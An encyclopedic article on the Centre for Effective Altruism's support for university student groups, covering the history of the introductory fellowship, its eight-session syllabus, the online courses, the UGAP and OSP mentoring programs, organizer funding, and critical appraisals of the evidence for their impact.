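# The Centre for Effective Altruism's university group support and introductory fellowships

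## How student groups came to teach a common course, up to 2021

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. It began in the early 2010s, and its main concerns are global poverty, the suffering of farmed animals, and existential risks, which are events, such as an engineered pandemic, that could kill everyone or ruin humanity's future. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is the nonprofit that runs the movement's conferences, online courses and web forum (the EA Forum), and supports its local groups. A university group is a student club, usually run by volunteers, that teaches these ideas on one campus and helps interested students plan careers around them. Moss's *Local EA group organizers survey 2019* received responses from 176 local groups, 66 of them student groups. By 2023 there were over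 150 university groups, according to CEA's job advertisement *University Group Coordinator*.

Most university groups center on an introductory fellowship, a course of about eight weeks with set readings and a weekly discussion. Students devised it and copied it from campus to campus for several years before CEA began to support a standard version and train people to teach it.

### Why students

CEA and its funders care about students mainly because students have not yet chosen careers. CEA's *A huge opportunity for impact* (2021) describes university as the last time most people seriously consider so many different paths. It also quotes Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in this area, who called these years "the critical age for taking on new values and career plans". Donations matter less, since few students have money to give. Kuhan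 Jeyapragasan, who took over Stanford's group in 2019, reported in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021) that career planning and mentorship attracted more sign-ups than anything else in the advertising. Jeyapragasan also made what organizers call the multiplier argument: a career lasts about 80,000 hours, and persuading one other person to switch to more useful work takes far fewer.

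CEA estimated the value of this work using a hypothetical full-time organizer at a top university who helps ten people a year into high-impact careers, each worth $2 million a year to the world for 40 years. Discounted at 20% a year, that comes to around $80 million for each year of organizing. CEA added that the real figure is lower, because some of the ten would have entered such careers anyway. The $2 million is the least certain part, as it relies on a rough estimate by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours.

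Open Philanthropy also surveyed 217 people whose careers it judged especially promising for the long-term future, asking what had helped them most. On average, they had first encountered EA ideas at college age, and local groups appeared most often among the biggest influences. Four university groups (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) accounted for 40 to 55% of all the impact credited to groups of any kind. This is decent evidence that groups mattered to people who ended up in such careers. Because the survey covered only those people, it doesn't measure how many other students attended the same meetings and changed nothing.

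### The format and its name

*We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships* (2021) describes the usual format, in which two to five fellows do the readings at home and meet a facilitator every week for six to ten weeks. The EA Forum's entry *Introductory fellowship* calls this a "high-fidelity" way of learning, meaning that it distorts the ideas less than a poster or a single talk would. Weekly meetings also keep people coming. Jeyapragasan wrote that Stanford's group gained no new committed members during the few years when it offered only open discussions and occasional talks, but gained a couple every quarter once it had a fellowship.

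Fellows try out the ideas in discussion. Two student journalists, Scott and Wall-Feng, sat in on a Harvard session in 2023 and wrote in *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* that it felt much like a class section. Two leaders and a handful of fellows went over terms such as "neglectedness" (how little others already do about a problem), then argued over which of four recommended charities they would give to. One fellow wondered whether vegetables rich in vitamin A might replace supplements.

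Students apply for the course by filling in a form, and often have an interview as well. Ben Kuhn, an early co-president of the Harvard group, thought that this process raised commitment. His theory, which he had not tested, was that students are keen in the first weeks of term but drop activities as coursework piles up, so it helps to have them promise at the start to attend (*Student group notes #6*). During and after the course, organizers meet fellows one-on-one to answer questions, talk through career plans and introduce them to people already doing the work.

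The name "fellowship" goes back at least to Kuhn's time, when Harvard ran a rather different "philanthropy fellowship". Fellows heard a series of speakers, had dinner with them, and ran a fundraiser at the end. Anyone could attend the talks, but the dinners were only for fellows, and the promised guests included the philosopher Peter Singer. Kuhn did not say where the word came from, but explained that fellows had to apply because people value membership more if a group seems hard to get into, "even if it isn't". Harvard turned away only a couple of applicants. Some later organizers disliked the effect. *EA Groups Should Rename Intro Fellowships for Better Clarity* (2022) objects that the word can sound religious, or more prestigious and official than the course is. The objection seems fair, since a fellowship elsewhere usually means a paid post and these fellows are unpaid. Several groups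 now say "seminar" or "program".

### Harvard, Yale and Stanford

By the spring of 2018, Harvard's fellowship had no central organization or orderly set of materials. That summer the group's board appointed a fellowship chair, known on the EA Forum as stecas, who wrote materials from scratch and renamed the course Arete, a Greek word for excellence or virtue. *The Arete Fellowship* (2019), the chair's report on the first year, describes a nine-week course with about an hour of reading a week, a short online form, and an hour's discussion over dinner. Fellows also wrote a blog post and took part in a giving game, an exercise in choosing between charities. Of 45 fellows that year, 43 finished and about half stayed involved in the club to some degree.

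The chair had designed the course materials for other groups to use and included a handover document. Within two semesters, groups at MIT, Duke, Stanford, Houston, North Carolina and Minerva had adopted the course. At least seven more colleges in the United States and Canada planned to start it in the autumn of 2019.

Yale had its own fellowship, and in the summer of 2020, with campuses closed, its organizers ran one online with students from two new groups, at McGill and Northeastern. Jessica McCurdy, who led it, reported the results in *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective* (2020). Eighty people applied, and the organizers invited 44 to interview and accepted 16. Fifteen took part, and all of them finished. Average attendance was 95%, and 14 fellows signed up for one or more one-on-one meetings. Ten of the 12 fellows from the three host universities went on to join their groups'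 boards, whereas an ordinary Yale fellowship produced two or three board members. McCurdy cautioned that students had little else to do that summer, few were about to graduate, and the organizers had promoted group organizing from the interviews onward. A before-and-after survey found one statistically significant change of opinion (more fellows strongly agreed that biosecurity needs more workers), but this is weak evidence because only 15 people answered a long list of questions.

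Stanford's group had effectively one organizer until 2019. Its first fellowship used a syllabus based on Harvard's and brought 15 to 20 people together for a single weekly discussion with catered food. One fellow became more involved afterwards, which Jeyapragasan attributed to a friendship with an organizer. The group then switched to sections of two to five fellows per organizer. Attendance and reading improved, five to ten fellows a term asked to do more, and one to three became highly engaged organizers. The group was also growing in other ways at the time, so the smaller sections may not fully explain these results.

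When the pandemic came, Stanford moved the course online and opened it to the public. Groups at UCLA, Caltech, Rice and Erasmus ran it jointly with Stanford, Jeyapragasan wrote on the forum as kuhanj in *Stanford EA has Grown During the Pandemic; Your Group Can Too* (2020). The post adds that over a dozen organizers from other countries took the course and that some of them then planned their own. Jeyapragasan later told 80,000 Hours that one term had 300 participants. Stanford's organizers also reached over 500 people by running the first worldwide rounds of what became EA Virtual Programs, CEA's online courses.

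Jeyapragasan thought other groups could repeat this growth, and estimated that a good fellowship plus one-on-ones with promising members would take 10 to 20 hours a week. But unlike most student organizers, Jeyapragasan had a CEA grant for 20 hours a week, worked about 40, and lived in the San Francisco Bay Area among many people willing to help.

### Could organizers pick the right applicants?

Yale EA was one of the few groups that advised others to be selective about whom they admitted to fellowships. Its organizers then noticed that some people who had barely got in were becoming very involved. McCurdy and Woodside checked whether their scoring of applicants had predicted engagement, and published the results in January 2021 as *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive of Eventual Engagement*.

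Interviewers scored each applicant from 1 to 5 on six scales, and the organizers added up the scores and admitted roughly the top 15. The criteria for summer 2020 were altruism, a drive to do as much good as possible, willingness to change career or donate, open-mindedness, enthusiasm, being new to EA, and fit for discussion. Reading the summer's 80 applications took a meeting of nearly four hours, and the roughly 40 interviews took 30 to 45 minutes each.

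To measure engagement, McCurdy and Woodside ranked the fellows within each cohort by what they did later. Becoming president of the Yale group ranked highest, followed by joining its executive team, and then by joining the board, attending regularly or mentoring. Facilitating a fellowship or taking the in-depth course ranked below these, and lower levels included attending a single later event and, at the bottom, dropping out for good. McCurdy and Woodside compared this ranking with the fellows' ranking by interview score using Spearman's rho. For *n* people without ties, rho is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the gap between a person's two ranks. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means no relation, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. No cohort had more than 17 fellows.

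| Cohort | Interviewed | Rho | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Fall 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

None of the four differs significantly from zero. McCurdy and Woodside reasoned that if the scores could not show which of the admitted people were better, there was no evidence that the last person admitted was better than the first one rejected.

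Readers of the post objected that this does not follow, because the analysis covered only applicants who had already been selected using the scores. A correlation calculated only among high scorers tends to be smaller than the correlation among everyone (statisticians call this restriction of range). One commenter gave the example of professional basketball, where height hardly predicts pay among the players, but teams still have good reason to consider height when choosing them. McCurdy and Woodside replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed in the two spring cohorts, so the restriction there was mild. Their reply is weak for summer 2020, when they took 16 out of about 40. Adding the rejected applicants to the analysis would not have solved the problem, because the fellowship itself makes people more engaged, so those who never took it would look unengaged however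 promising they were.

The small numbers are a bigger problem. Every interval in the table is wide enough to include a strong positive correlation, and all but the one for fall 2019 also include a strong negative one. Combining the four cohorts, with about 15 fellows in each, helps a little. The average rho is about −0.05, with an interval of very roughly −0.3 to 0.25. A strong correlation among admitted fellows therefore looks unlikely, but a modest one remains possible, and it would probably be larger across the whole pool of applicants. Another problem is that the ranking rewarded loyalty to the Yale group, so a fellow who left for an important job and never came back to a meeting would rank near the bottom.

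The study does support a narrower, practical point that McCurdy and Woodside made in the comments. Selection took a lot of effort and was open to unconscious bias, and after two years they had no sign that it worked. They kept the form and the interview as a test of commitment but planned to accept everyone above a low bar, up to 30 fellows instead of 15, and to guarantee a later place to anyone who didn't fit. That required six facilitators, some of whom knew EA only through the previous semester's fellowship. Yale had already admitted everyone it interviewed in the fall of 2020, which would allow a cleaner test of selection once those fellows had time to get involved or drift away.

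### Paid organizers for a few universities

A course open to nearly everyone needs people to run it, and CEA's first approach was to pay them. Its Community Building Grants, which funded Jeyapragasan, began in 2018 and typically ranged from $5,000 to $100,000. According to CEA's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019), the program particularly favored groups that wanted to move from volunteers to full-time paid organizers. CEA raised the bar for new grants in 2019 and closed general applications in August 2020. The program stayed small, and in early 2021 it was funding 16 groups, counting cities and countries as well as universities.

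CEA then further narrowed the universities it prioritized to a short list of "focus universities", chosen mainly for their record of producing influential graduates such as Nobel laureates, politicians and major philanthropists. By the autumn of 2021 the list had 17 universities, of which 13 were American and the others were Oxford, Cambridge, the London School of Economics and Hong Kong University. Thirteen of the 17 groups had funding for a part-time or full-time organizer in the 2021–22 school year, up from 6 the year before. CEA did not claim all the credit for this increase, since others had also been encouraging students to apply. Most of the new grants were for part-time work. The 24 that CEA approved that quarter added up to 7.4 full-time posts, an average of about a day and a half a week each.

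Groups elsewhere could still get online materials, advice by phone or message, and small sums for food and books. They could also ask a separate body, the EA Infrastructure Fund, to pay an organizer. But in the third quarter of 2021, CEA's staff held over 100 support calls with organizers at the 17 focus universities, and about 65 under its general support for group leaders everywhere. CEA had no program to guide a few new volunteers through their first semester. It could not easily have extended the grants to cover this, because staff assessed applicants one by one and were already busy with renewals.

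One commenter on the 2021 changes, thinking mostly of cities, asked why CEA was concentrating on places whose groups already had capable leaders when smaller communities might gain more. CEA mentioned in its reply a new job developing university support that could work at scale for volunteer-run groups, and McCurdy took the job. The plan was to help two or three volunteers at any university start a group and run an introductory fellowship in its first semester, with templates, training, calls and some funding. Seven groups joined the pilot in 2021. In a later forum reply, CEA said that new organizers were already asking for this kind of help and that it expected to help start about 20 groups in a single semester. The pilot grew into the University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP).

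## The introductory syllabus and the online courses, 2021 to 2026

Two or three new volunteers can run an introductory fellowship in their first semester only if someone has already written the course. CEA's staff write it, and in August 2022 they replaced their syllabus with a new one of eight sessions. They published it on the EA Forum as the fourth edition of the *EA Handbook*, and as a Google Doc that groups could copy and edit. CEA encouraged every group to switch, but acknowledged that the syllabus was not perfect and that some groups would have good reasons to adapt it.

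*Running Program Sessions*, an older guide for discussion leaders, lists the previous topics in order: two weeks on effectiveness, then compassion, longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority), existential risk, emerging technologies, accurate judgment, and putting the ideas into practice. CEA's main change in 2022 was to give more room to general principles and thinking tools, such as making tradeoffs and seeking the truth, and relatively less to particular causes, because it considered these principles the most important things for students to take away. It also wanted to add good writing from the previous couple of years. Preparation time stayed about the same, at 2 to 2.5 hours a session.

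### The eight sessions

CEA's *Introduction to Effective Altruism*, a slightly later copy of the 2022 syllabus, lists all the readings and exercises. Five of the eight sessions have a written exercise to do at home.

The Effectiveness Mindset starts from the fact that time and money are limited, so helping some people means not helping others. One core reading is Holly Elmore's short essay *We are in triage every second of every day*. CEA also wants students to adopt a "scout mindset", trying to find out what is true instead of defending what they already believe. There is no exercise, but a question in the older guide illustrates the tradeoff in whom to help. Students have £100,000 to divide between a charity that saves a life for £20,000 and another that saves one for £15,000. An even split saves about 5.8 lives on average and giving everything to the cheaper charity saves about 6.7, so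 the other charity should get nothing.

In Differences in Impact, students learn that some ways of helping do many times more good than others, with global health as the example. The readings include *The moral imperative towards cost-effectiveness* and a short guide to Fermi estimates, which are calculations from approximate figures. For the exercise, students estimate their lifetime income and work out what a tenth of it would achieve at each of three charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. They then choose one of the three to receive $1,000.

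Radical Empathy is about who deserves moral concern, and animals in factory farms are the main case. Students read an excerpt from Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, then write a letter to an imaginary friend from the past who is complicit in slavery or another injustice of the time, to try to change the friend's mind. They also learn about expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The older guide taught this with a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. The gamble has the higher expected value, because 0.9 × 500 = 450. Half the group got the same choice described in terms of deaths, with either 100 people dying for certain or a 10% chance that 500 die. People often pick the safe option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

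"Our Final Century?" introduces existential risks, with a human-made pandemic as the main example. The core reading is a chapter of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and there is no exercise. Students also learn to compare problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much difference extra work would make).

Longtermism now comes after existential risk, in "What Could the Future Hold? And Why Care?" Students read the first chapter of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and the essay *Why I am probably not a longtermist*. In the exercise, they consider whether they would save 100 people today by burying toxic waste that will kill thousands in 200 years, and whether it would matter if the waste leaked after 2,000 years instead. They then spend half an hour with an app that trains calibration, the skill of being right about 60% of the time when they say they are 60% sure.

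The AI session, originally called Smarter Than Us, is based mainly on Kelsey Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018). Piper argues that AI may surpass people in many areas, and that it is hard to predict how more capable systems will behave because they learn from vast amounts of data and can find solutions nobody expected. AI systems might also help design better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. Other readings cover why it could be hard to align AI with human intentions, when advanced AI might arrive, and what policy and research work could help.

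Students also read the practical part of *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an 80,000 Hours article. An early version put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at around 10%, but noted that some experts thought it was as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%. It also argued that the problem was neglected, with about $50 million spent on reducing the worst risks in 2020 and billions on making AI more capable. The week has no exercise, but it introduces Bayes' rule as a thinking tool for updating beliefs on new evidence. Under the rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. CEA offers several critiques of the case about AI, all as optional reading.

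"What Do You Think?" is for criticism. Students read *Notes on Effective Altruism*, a recent critique, and a short piece on forming one's own impressions before deferring to others. In the exercise, they look for the strongest case against an idea from the course that they now accept, then the strongest case for one they doubt.

Putting it Into Practice covers careers and donations. Students write down which problems seem most pressing, what they are most unsure about, and how they could test their uncertainties and abilities over the next few weeks. The longest reading, at 40 minutes, is Holden Karnofsky's advice on career choice for longtermists. CEA suggests skimming it and notes that the advice may also apply to other parts of EA.

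### How much of the course is about AI?

CEA's estimates of core reading time in August 2022 add up to 748 minutes, or about twelve and a half hours.

| Session | Minutes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Effectiveness Mindset | 97 | 13% |
| Differences in Impact | 84 | 11% |
| Radical Empathy | 113 | 15% |
| Our Final Century? | 132 | 18% |
| What Could the Future Hold? And Why Care? | 59 | 8% |
| Smarter Than Us | 115 | 15% |
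| What Do You Think? | 98 | 13% |
| Putting it Into Practice | 50 | 7% |

The AI session makes up about 15% of the reading, and the three sessions on existential risk, the long-term future and AI together make up about 41%. These figures are rough, and the shares are 17% and 48% when calculated from the later Google Doc, which gives times for most individual readings. Much of the difference comes from the session on criticism, for which the Google Doc lists only 22 minutes of timed reading.

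But the three sessions also contain general material, such as Bayes' rule and the method for comparing problems. Sorting the timed readings by subject instead gives 85 minutes on AI, 85 on global health and poverty, 51 on pandemics and 51 on animals. Existential risk of every kind takes up about a quarter of the total, or a bit over a third if the session on longtermism is included. Students therefore read considerably more about existential risk than about either poverty or animals.

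### Changes since 2022

CEA has revised the syllabus since then, though apparently piecemeal. The AI session now has the plainer title *6. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)*. It no longer covers Bayes' rule, and it now includes *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* and a 2023 article by Max Roser on when experts expect advanced AI, so the revision dates from 2023 or later. In *2. Differences in impact*, thinking on the margin (asking what the next dollar would achieve, rather than the average dollar) has replaced Fermi estimates. Expected value has moved to *4. Our final century?*, which also assigns only the first part of an article on existential risk. Even the newer AI readings are old for this subject, since AI systems have changed so much in the past three years.

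The introductory syllabus does not seem to have had a complete overhaul. *We're revamping the Intro Fellowship!* (Jemima, 2025) is an April Fools' joke, signed by the "Steward of Gondor Uni Groups Team", that announces a new course consisting of a six-month group hike to destroy a dangerous technology. The joke seems to draw on real complaints that the syllabus was about three years old, that organizers had asked for an update, and that students often skipped the readings.

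### The online courses

People can also take the course without a local group, through EA Virtual Programs, which CEA now lists as Courses. In July 2021 CEA announced that it would start a new round every month. According to CEA's current page for applicants, *Intro to effective altruism*, the course is free and open to anyone over 18 who speaks enough English to join a discussion. Each group has four to eight participants and one facilitator, and meets online for an hour and a half a week for eight weeks. Participants also spend about two hours a week preparing. Facilitators don't have to work for CEA, and recent ones include a campaigner against factory farming and a corporate finance professional.

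The older guide tells facilitators that their job is to get participants talking to each other, not to teach. Its sample 90-minute session has half an hour of discussion and half an hour for an exercise and further discussion, with the rest for chat, an icebreaker, a break and a closing round. It recommends at least 20 minutes of socializing in each of the first two sessions, on the theory that people who know and like each other are more likely to stay involved.

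CEA also runs the In-Depth EA Program, for people who have finished the introductory course or already know the material. In 2026 CEA scheduled a reading group on *The Precipice* from September 6 to November 8. CEA's *Courses on effective altruism* lists the latest introductory and in-depth rounds for November 2 to December 27. CEA also offers an online bootcamp for people who want to move into a high-impact career. It includes exercises and feedback from advisors, and participants help keep one another on track. CEA launched the bootcamp in 2025 as a four-day course and most recently listed it for October 12 to 25, 2026.

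*CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the online courses had 561 graduates in 2024 and 769 in 2025, a rise of 37%. Growth across all of CEA's programs was 20 to 25%, after two years of moderate decline. The graduate totals cover all the online courses and may include the new bootcamp, so they don't show how much the introductory course grew by itself. They also leave out people who started a course and dropped out. In 2022, CEA gave an outside reviewer figures on 1,284 participants in the introductory course, which put the dropout rate between 34% and 61%, depending on how one counts.

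### Criticisms of the content

In September 2021, a student organizer complained on the EA Forum that the online syllabus left out s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale. The organizer saw this as a sign of groupthink, arguing that "longtermism" had come to mean mostly preventing extinction and that many students were adopting the views of organizations like 80,000 Hours without thinking much about their own.

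One commenter replied that s-risks could put off newcomers who had spent only a few hours on these topics, and that a short course has to omit many other important ideas too. A second organizer did not feel ready to lead a discussion about s-risks. Another commenter thought s-risks were easier to explain than extinction, because people readily agree that terrible things should be prevented, whereas the case against extinction also relies on the value of a future that hasn't happened yet. CEA has since made a talk on s-risks required reading in the AI session, which addresses the specific complaint, though it may not have been a response to it.

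The worry about deference is harder to settle. CEA now devotes a session to criticism and tells students not to take the readings at face value. The older guide also has facilitators ask a group that agrees on something why it might be wrong. But the same guide includes the question of whether we should set priorities as the doctor James Orbinski did when there were too many casualties to treat, and gives the answer "Yes!" According to another critic, a friend raised objections at the first session of a university course. The organizers thanked the friend but gave no satisfying answer, then built the later sessions on the disputed claims. This is a second-hand story about one group, but it points to a weakness in the design, since the session for criticism is the seventh of eight.

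### Criticisms of the format, and some alternatives

*We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships*, written by an organizer at the University of Pennsylvania, objects mainly to the pace. It argues that an hour of discussion a week is too slow for the most eager students, who lose momentum between meetings and may be stuck with a weak group for eight weeks. It also argues that an hour is too short for the long late-night conversations that can change someone's plans. The post proposes a three-day retreat, a self-paced course, a three-week sprint, and a course built around small projects instead of readings.

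It also gives the case for going slowly. Students have time to think, look for counterarguments and talk to people outside the group, and the author admits that a career change after a three-day retreat would be a bit suspicious. A commenter, Mauricio, added that people rarely absorb an idea like "maybe animals matter" from a brief summary, and worried that students doing projects would leave having learned little about EA. An organizer at the University of Chicago agreed that the course felt slow and said that some fellows wanted to start applying the ideas by about week five, but thought that attending every week alongside other work was a useful sign of who would stay involved after college. Another commenter suggested that self-motivated people don't need a fellowship, because they can read on their own and mainly need introductions to others in the movement.

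The outside reviewer who obtained the dropout figures also objected that the courses ignored research on how people learn. The review, from August 2022, rated several introductory courses on 21 features, such as quizzes, feedback and video. The reviewer found too little of all three, and described the *EA Handbook* as a collection of posts that mostly weren't written for a course. The reviewer was not an expert in the research and warned against adding up the ratings, so the ratings can't show which course teaches best. The reviewer accepted that live discussions, which most of the other courses lack, might justify having a facilitator for every four to six people, and still considered CEA's online course the best option for most people.

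An organizer called Joris gave the clearest early report of a shorter course in a comment on the Pennsylvania post. Joris's group had run the fellowship in four weeks, raising the work from about 2.5 to about 4 hours a week, and then held a retreat. The group covered most of the usual content in about 16 hours of work instead of 20. Joris thought people were more willing to commit to four weeks, but had no comparison group, and warned that missing a session or two because of exams matters more in a short course.

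Another group started with projects at its own school, such as improving student wellness or cutting carbon emissions. Before the projects were finished, its organizer concluded that they did not convey what EA was about unless students already knew the basics. The group planned to teach the eight-week course over about four weeks of the winter break. The organizer's conclusion supports Mauricio's worry, although projects limited to one school are a poor test because they rule out most of the causes the course covers.

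Organizers have kept experimenting with the format. *Introductory fellowship* links to their reports on a retreat version (2022), a course with no homework (2023), a project-based course (2024) and a weekend course run by EA Estonia (2026). An adaptation of CEA's syllabus for groups whose members don't do the readings sets aside the first hour of each two-hour meeting for everyone to read.

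## Mentoring and funding organizers: UGAP and OSP, 2021 to 2026

Even with a syllabus, organizers have to find students, book rooms and lead discussions, and most people who start an EA group have never run one before. UGAP mentored these beginners for one semester, usually with a stipend, and their main job was to run their first introductory fellowship.

### A semester in UGAP

The semester opened with an online kickoff session. In *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers*, McCurdy wrote that staff told attendees to put honesty and learning first, spend most effort on the most interested members, and avoid being "too salesy", because not everyone will agree with EA ideas. CEA then matched each organizer with a mentor who had run a university group, considering experience, strengths and whether the two were likely to get along. The pair met weekly for the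 first one to three months and every two weeks after that. Mentors commented on the group's plans, helped with practical problems and checked that things got done. Organizers also had a resource guide, a handbook on recruiting students on campus, and training in leading discussions. CEA held back part of the stipend until the end of the semester so it could check whether organizers had met its requirements.

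The largest round ran from August to December 2022. *Retrospective* (Joris, McCurdy and colleagues, 2023) reported that 63 groups in 21 countries completed it. Of the 112 organizers, 104 received a stipend. When asked how likely they were to recommend UGAP to a new group, 58 organizers gave an average score of 9.04 out of 10, and they rated the mentor meetings as its most valuable part. The round took about 11 months of staff time, or under four working days per group, excluding mentors' hours.

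CEA had tried to reach more groups that summer with a two-week starter program, which offered 81 groups a guide, a kickoff and one call with a mentor. It had expected to run short of mentors for UGAP and wanted to give something to the groups it couldn't take. It also hoped to learn which groups were ready. CEA ended up having enough mentors, and some organizers felt that their mentoring call was really a job interview. CEA also admitted to missed deadlines, unclear messages and late printed materials while it was training two new staff. Its most serious mistake was probably encouraging a few people to start groups before they knew enough about EA. It merged the starter program into UGAP the next semester.

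### From UGAP to OSP

About a fifth of the organizers in that round already had some experience, and several told CEA that parts of UGAP weren't useful to them. CEA began piloting the Organizer Support Program (OSP) for established groups, which offered mentoring but no stipend. By autumn 2023, OSP had 68 participants and UGAP had 43. Late that year, CEA merged the two programs under the name OSP to reduce overhead. It also stopped guaranteeing stipends to organizers of new groups because it thought the money could do more good elsewhere.

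According to *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up to?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024), 189 organizers from 34 countries took part in OSP in 2024. CEA accepted just over three quarters of applicants in each of that year's two rounds. The basic program had shrunk to three weeks of mentoring before the semester, but many participants kept their mentor until the semester ended.

CEA's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* lists similar terms for autumn 2026. Organizers get at least three one-hour meetings with a mentor, a kickoff and four optional workshops, and CEA recommends continuing with a call every week or two. Applicants should have spent at least 20 hours engaging seriously with EA ideas, and their group should be planning an introductory fellowship or something like it. CEA advises anyone who can't fit in a fellowship to skip OSP and run something lighter, such as a book club. New organizers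 still get most of what UGAP taught, including a plan for the first semester and a workshop on leading discussions. There is no stipend, but CEA asks people to get in touch if that would stop them from applying. City and national groups can now join too.

### Who pays for the groups

CEA was never the only source of money for organizers. Until the summer of 2022, they could apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which approved just under 85% of applications from university groups. The fund then stopped funding university organizers. It was short of staff, and its managers thought student organizers influenced the movement's culture so much that a funder with more time to think about strategy should choose them.

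Open Philanthropy took over with its University Organizer Fellowship, which paid part-time and full-time organizers at any university and covered group expenses. Bergal and Zabel, who worked on the program, said they looked above all for organizers who were truth-seeking and understood their subject. They considered an ambitious organizer with a weak grasp of the ideas riskier than an unambitious one, because the ambitious organizer could misrepresent the ideas to more students. They had offered funding to 47 of the first 78 organizers they assessed (60%).

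Zabel defended fairly generous pay for organizers. If, for example, raising an organizer's wage from $20 to $35 an hour made a group five percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than average, Zabel was confident that the raise would be worth the money, given how many people in promising careers credited a student group. But Zabel was not sure that higher pay would have this effect, and called it an experiment. Zabel also worried that outsiders would find the spending frivolous, and that it would attract people who did not share the funder's goals, which would be hard to detect because a group's results are hard to measure.

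Some recipients also had doubts. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), Dave Banerjee, who had just resigned as president of Columbia's group, described being paid "an outrageous amount of money" to run a student club. Banerjee thought most organizers came from wealthy families and would have done the work anyway, and suggested paying only those in financial need or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour. McCurdy replied that the stipend had let her replace several part-time jobs with group work when she was a student. By then, CEA had made its own stipends opt-in and was considering whether to end them.

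Open Philanthropy stopped taking applications from EA university groups at the end of 2024 and handed this area over to CEA, though it said it valued student groups as much as before. CEA had already taken over the grants of the only two full-time organizers, but it did not replace the pay for part-time ones. One organizer, who ran a new group alone, objected that a part-time grant had made the group possible, and that without such grants only well-off students might be able to organize. Another commenter pointed to a survey in which 56% of full-time undergraduates in the UK had paid jobs. The argument depends on how many organizers took the money because they needed it, and nobody seems to have published figures on that.

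The remaining funding, CEA's Group Support Funding (now called Group Support Grants), pays for expenses such as food, books, advertising, venues and retreats. From August 2023 to June 2024 it gave $122,077 to 52 groups, an average of about $2,350 each. That is near the bottom of the range of $2,000 to $8,000 a year that CEA described as usual in January 2025. A grant lasts up to 12 months, and according to CEA's *Group Support Grants*, a group needs at least one organizer whom CEA has approved for funding.

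CEA stopped all payments in June and July 2025 while it was separating from its parent organization, Effective Ventures. It expected the pause to mainly affect universities whose semesters start around then, such as some in Australia, Brazil and India (*Important announcement for groups*). Payments resumed on August 11, and CEA invited EA groups of every type and size to apply, saying that too few had applied in the past (*Apply now*).

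### Ten pilot universities

With OSP running steadily, CEA went back to giving some universities much more help than others. In July 2024 it started Early OSP for 15 organizers at ten universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. Mentoring began in July instead of late August. The organizers planned their semester together at a retreat in Boston, and CEA arranged a workshop for November on what to do with students who had finished the fellowship.

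CEA favored these ten universities for their record of producing influential graduates, much as it had its old focus universities. In *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*, CEA Groups Team, Joris and colleagues (2024) wrote that they also hoped to find methods there that groups elsewhere could copy. By the 2026–27 school year, they wanted each group to have at least 50 students complete the fellowship and at least eight new people a year taking significant actions because of EA.

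Joris Pijpers, who led the team, wrote that most of the talented people EA would want are not at these few universities, and regretted that so few people have so much say in how the world turns out. But since those few do have more influence, Pijpers thought it right to spend some extra effort on them now that the broad program was secure. In the previous six months, the team had spent about 20% of its time on the ten universities and at least 30% on broad support. It had fewer than three full-time staff, and it dropped its winter retreat and summer internship that year to make room for OSP and the pilot.

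The pilot universities then grew much faster than the rest. Li and colleagues give counts for 2024 and 2025, but several of the growth percentages in their table don't match those counts. For the pilot groups, they seem to have given the 2025 count as a percentage of the 2024 count, so a doubling appears as growth of about 200% instead of 100%. The table below shows growth recalculated from the counts.

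| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth from the counts | Growth as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship graduates, broad program | ~650 | ~700 | 8% | 9% |
| Fellowship graduates, pilot universities | 113 | 235 | 108% | 209% |
| Highly engaged members, broad program | ~200 | ~275 | 38% | 135% |
| Highly engaged members, pilot universities | 36 | 84 | 133% | 233% |

The total number of graduates rose from about 763 to about 935, and the pilot universities accounted for roughly 70% of the increase. They started from a low base because CEA had to revive several of their groups, including Stanford's, which had been among the strongest in 2020. CEA also supported more groups in 2025 than in 2024, so part of the growth may come from adding groups rather than improving existing ones. If there were still ten pilot groups, they averaged about 24 graduates each, less than half the target of 50.

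### Would the students have done it anyway?

None of these figures shows what would have happened without CEA. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they "explicitly aren't yet modeling counterfactual impact". In February 2026, a staff member who had just joined CEA to build up its evaluation work said that measuring the effect on careers and donations was a top priority, but had no results yet. The high satisfaction scores don't help much, because students who get free advice from a friendly mentor will tend to recommend it whether or not their group would have managed without it.

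The best evidence of what UGAP changed comes from its autumn 2022 round, when CEA asked organizers what their semester would have looked like without the program. Only 20 answered, in their own words, and some of their answers fall under more than one heading. Ten said their semester would have been the same or very similar, and 11 said they would still have run a fellowship. Six would not have run one, and three would not have been organizers at all. Almost all said they would have felt less supported or less confident. If the other organizers were like these 20, UGAP was responsible for about three in ten of the fellowships and made the rest easier to run. That would be a decent result for a few days of staff time per group, but 20 answers from people who had just received help, and in most cases money, are not enough to establish it.

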